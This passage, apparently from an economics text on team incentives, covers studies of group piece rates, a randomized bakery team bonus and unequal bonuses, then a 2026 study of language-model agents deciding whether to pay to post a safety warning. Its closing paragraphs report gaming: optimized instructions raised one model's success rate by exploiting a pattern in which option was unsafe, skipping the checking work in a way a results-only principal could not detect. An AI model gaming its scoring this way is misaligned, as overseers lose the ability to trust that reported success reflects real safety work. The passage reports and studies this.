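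Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, in *Team incentives and worker heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates over three years. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average, but the organization of the work and the choice of colleagues changed along with the pay scheme. More productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them earned less as a result, and the earliest teams improved most. The first volunteers may have been the people best suited to teamwork, so the average gain is a poor guide to what would happen if an employer forced everyone into teams.

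Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider range of abilities were more productive. This fits the idea that better workers taught the others or pressed them to work faster. Group pay gives a skilled worker a reason to do both, whereas under an individual piece rate the worker loses pay for time spent helping or pressing a colleague. The 14 percent gain therefore doesn't show that people shirk less when they share a reward, because the benefits of cooperation may have outweighed some free-riding.

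An experiment at a German bakery chain provides cleaner evidence, because the shops that received a team bonus were chosen at random. Guido Friebel, Matthias Heinz and colleagues report the results in *Team Incentives and Performance* (2017). The experiment covered 193 shops with about 1,300 employees, or around seven per team. The bonus raised sales by 3 percent, and each dollar spent on it brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. When the chain later extended the bonus to the other shops, their performance caught up.

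Random assignment rules out the explanation that better shops chose the bonus. The researchers found that complementary efforts seemed important to how the bonus worked, while peer pressure did little to overcome free-riding. This differs from the account of Continental, perhaps because serving customers in a small shop depends directly on colleagues working together. Like Lavy's study, this one compared the bonus with no bonus, so individual bonuses might have been more profitable.

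### Unequal bonuses for equal work

Winter's theory predicts that when efforts are complements, a principal who wants effort to be the only equilibrium should pay identical agents differently. Sebastian Goerg, Sebastian Kube and Ro'i Zultan tested this in *Treating Equals Unequally* (2010), using a laboratory experiment that varied rewards and production technology. Unequal rewards could raise productivity by helping team members coordinate, and resentment at unequal treatment did not cancel the benefit. The size of the effect depended strongly on the technology.

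The running example shows why the size of the total bonus matters in such a test. Two equal bonuses of 8.33 would cost the manufacturer as much as Winter's 12.5 and 4.17, and would motivate anyone who thought the other at least 25 percent likely to work. With that budget, unequal pay has an advantage only among people more pessimistic than that. Strangers in a laboratory may be more pessimistic than colleagues, who can also compare pay over months and hold a grudge.

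### Language models as agents

Software agents built on language models now divide work among themselves, and one agent's checking may mainly benefit another. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a game based on Holmström's model of teams. Each agent chooses from several options without knowing which one is unsafe. Another agent can discover the unsafe option and post a warning, which Malenfant calls querying. An agent that queries gives up a reward of 0.35 for a simple task of its own and incurs a query cost k. The team succeeds if every agent makes the best safe choice.

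In the main test of incentives, two agents divided a reward of 1 for team success, and Malenfant varied the share α that went to the model. The partner followed a script, which ensured that querying always led to success and not querying always led to failure. Querying therefore brought the model α and cost it 0.35 + k, so a self-interested agent should query only if

α ≥ 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, for example, the threshold is 0.45. At a share of 0.40, querying lowers the model's net payoff by 0.05 but raises the team's total payoff by 0.55.

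Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. Three of them switched between querying and not querying close to the predicted threshold. The next table gives the average distance between their actual and predicted thresholds, and how often they queried when doing so would lower their payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05.

| Model | Average error | Loss of 0.05 | No difference | Gain of 0.05 |
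|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

The models were told the payoffs, and all five correctly identified the more profitable choice at least 99.7 percent of the time. The experiment therefore tests whether a model acts on incentives it can already identify, not whether it can work them out from experience, as a salesperson has to. Because the partner was scripted, there was also no uncertainty about whether a warning would be useful.

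The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every combination of share and cost. Fable 5 queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions where querying was privately unprofitable. Opus queried in 46.3 percent of them, but in only 14.8 percent of those just below the threshold, so it must have queried more often when its share was further below the threshold. This is the opposite of what self-interest predicts. Its small average error makes it look more responsive to incentives than it was. Fable 5 and Opus sometimes wrote that they would lose by querying but gave priority to protecting the other agent.

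Sol and Fable behaved differently when both partners were models and neither followed a script. With equal shares, a self-interested agent would stop querying once the cost of querying, k, exceeded 0.15, but the pair would gain from both querying until k reached 0.30. Sol queried 98.9 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4.4 percent at 0.40. It therefore often queried when a self-interested agent would not, perhaps because it took the pair's joint score as its goal. Fable queried 55.6 percent of the time when querying was free and 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded.

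Fable's apparent generosity in the scripted test thus poorly predicted how it would act with a real partner. The unscripted results are less precise because they include only 45 episodes at each cost. Some failures also had nothing to do with incentives. In the standard version of the game, fewer than half of Fable's responses followed the required format, so a low success rate could reflect confusion as well as shirking.

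Malenfant also used an automatic method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's team success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its querying rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. In this version of the game, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to avoid it. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5 percent. When the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

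A second method credited querying only if it improved the outcome in all of several cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Under the resulting instructions, Muse always queried and its teams always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. In the original game, a principal who saw only the team's results could not have told these instructions from the ones under which agents skipped the work.
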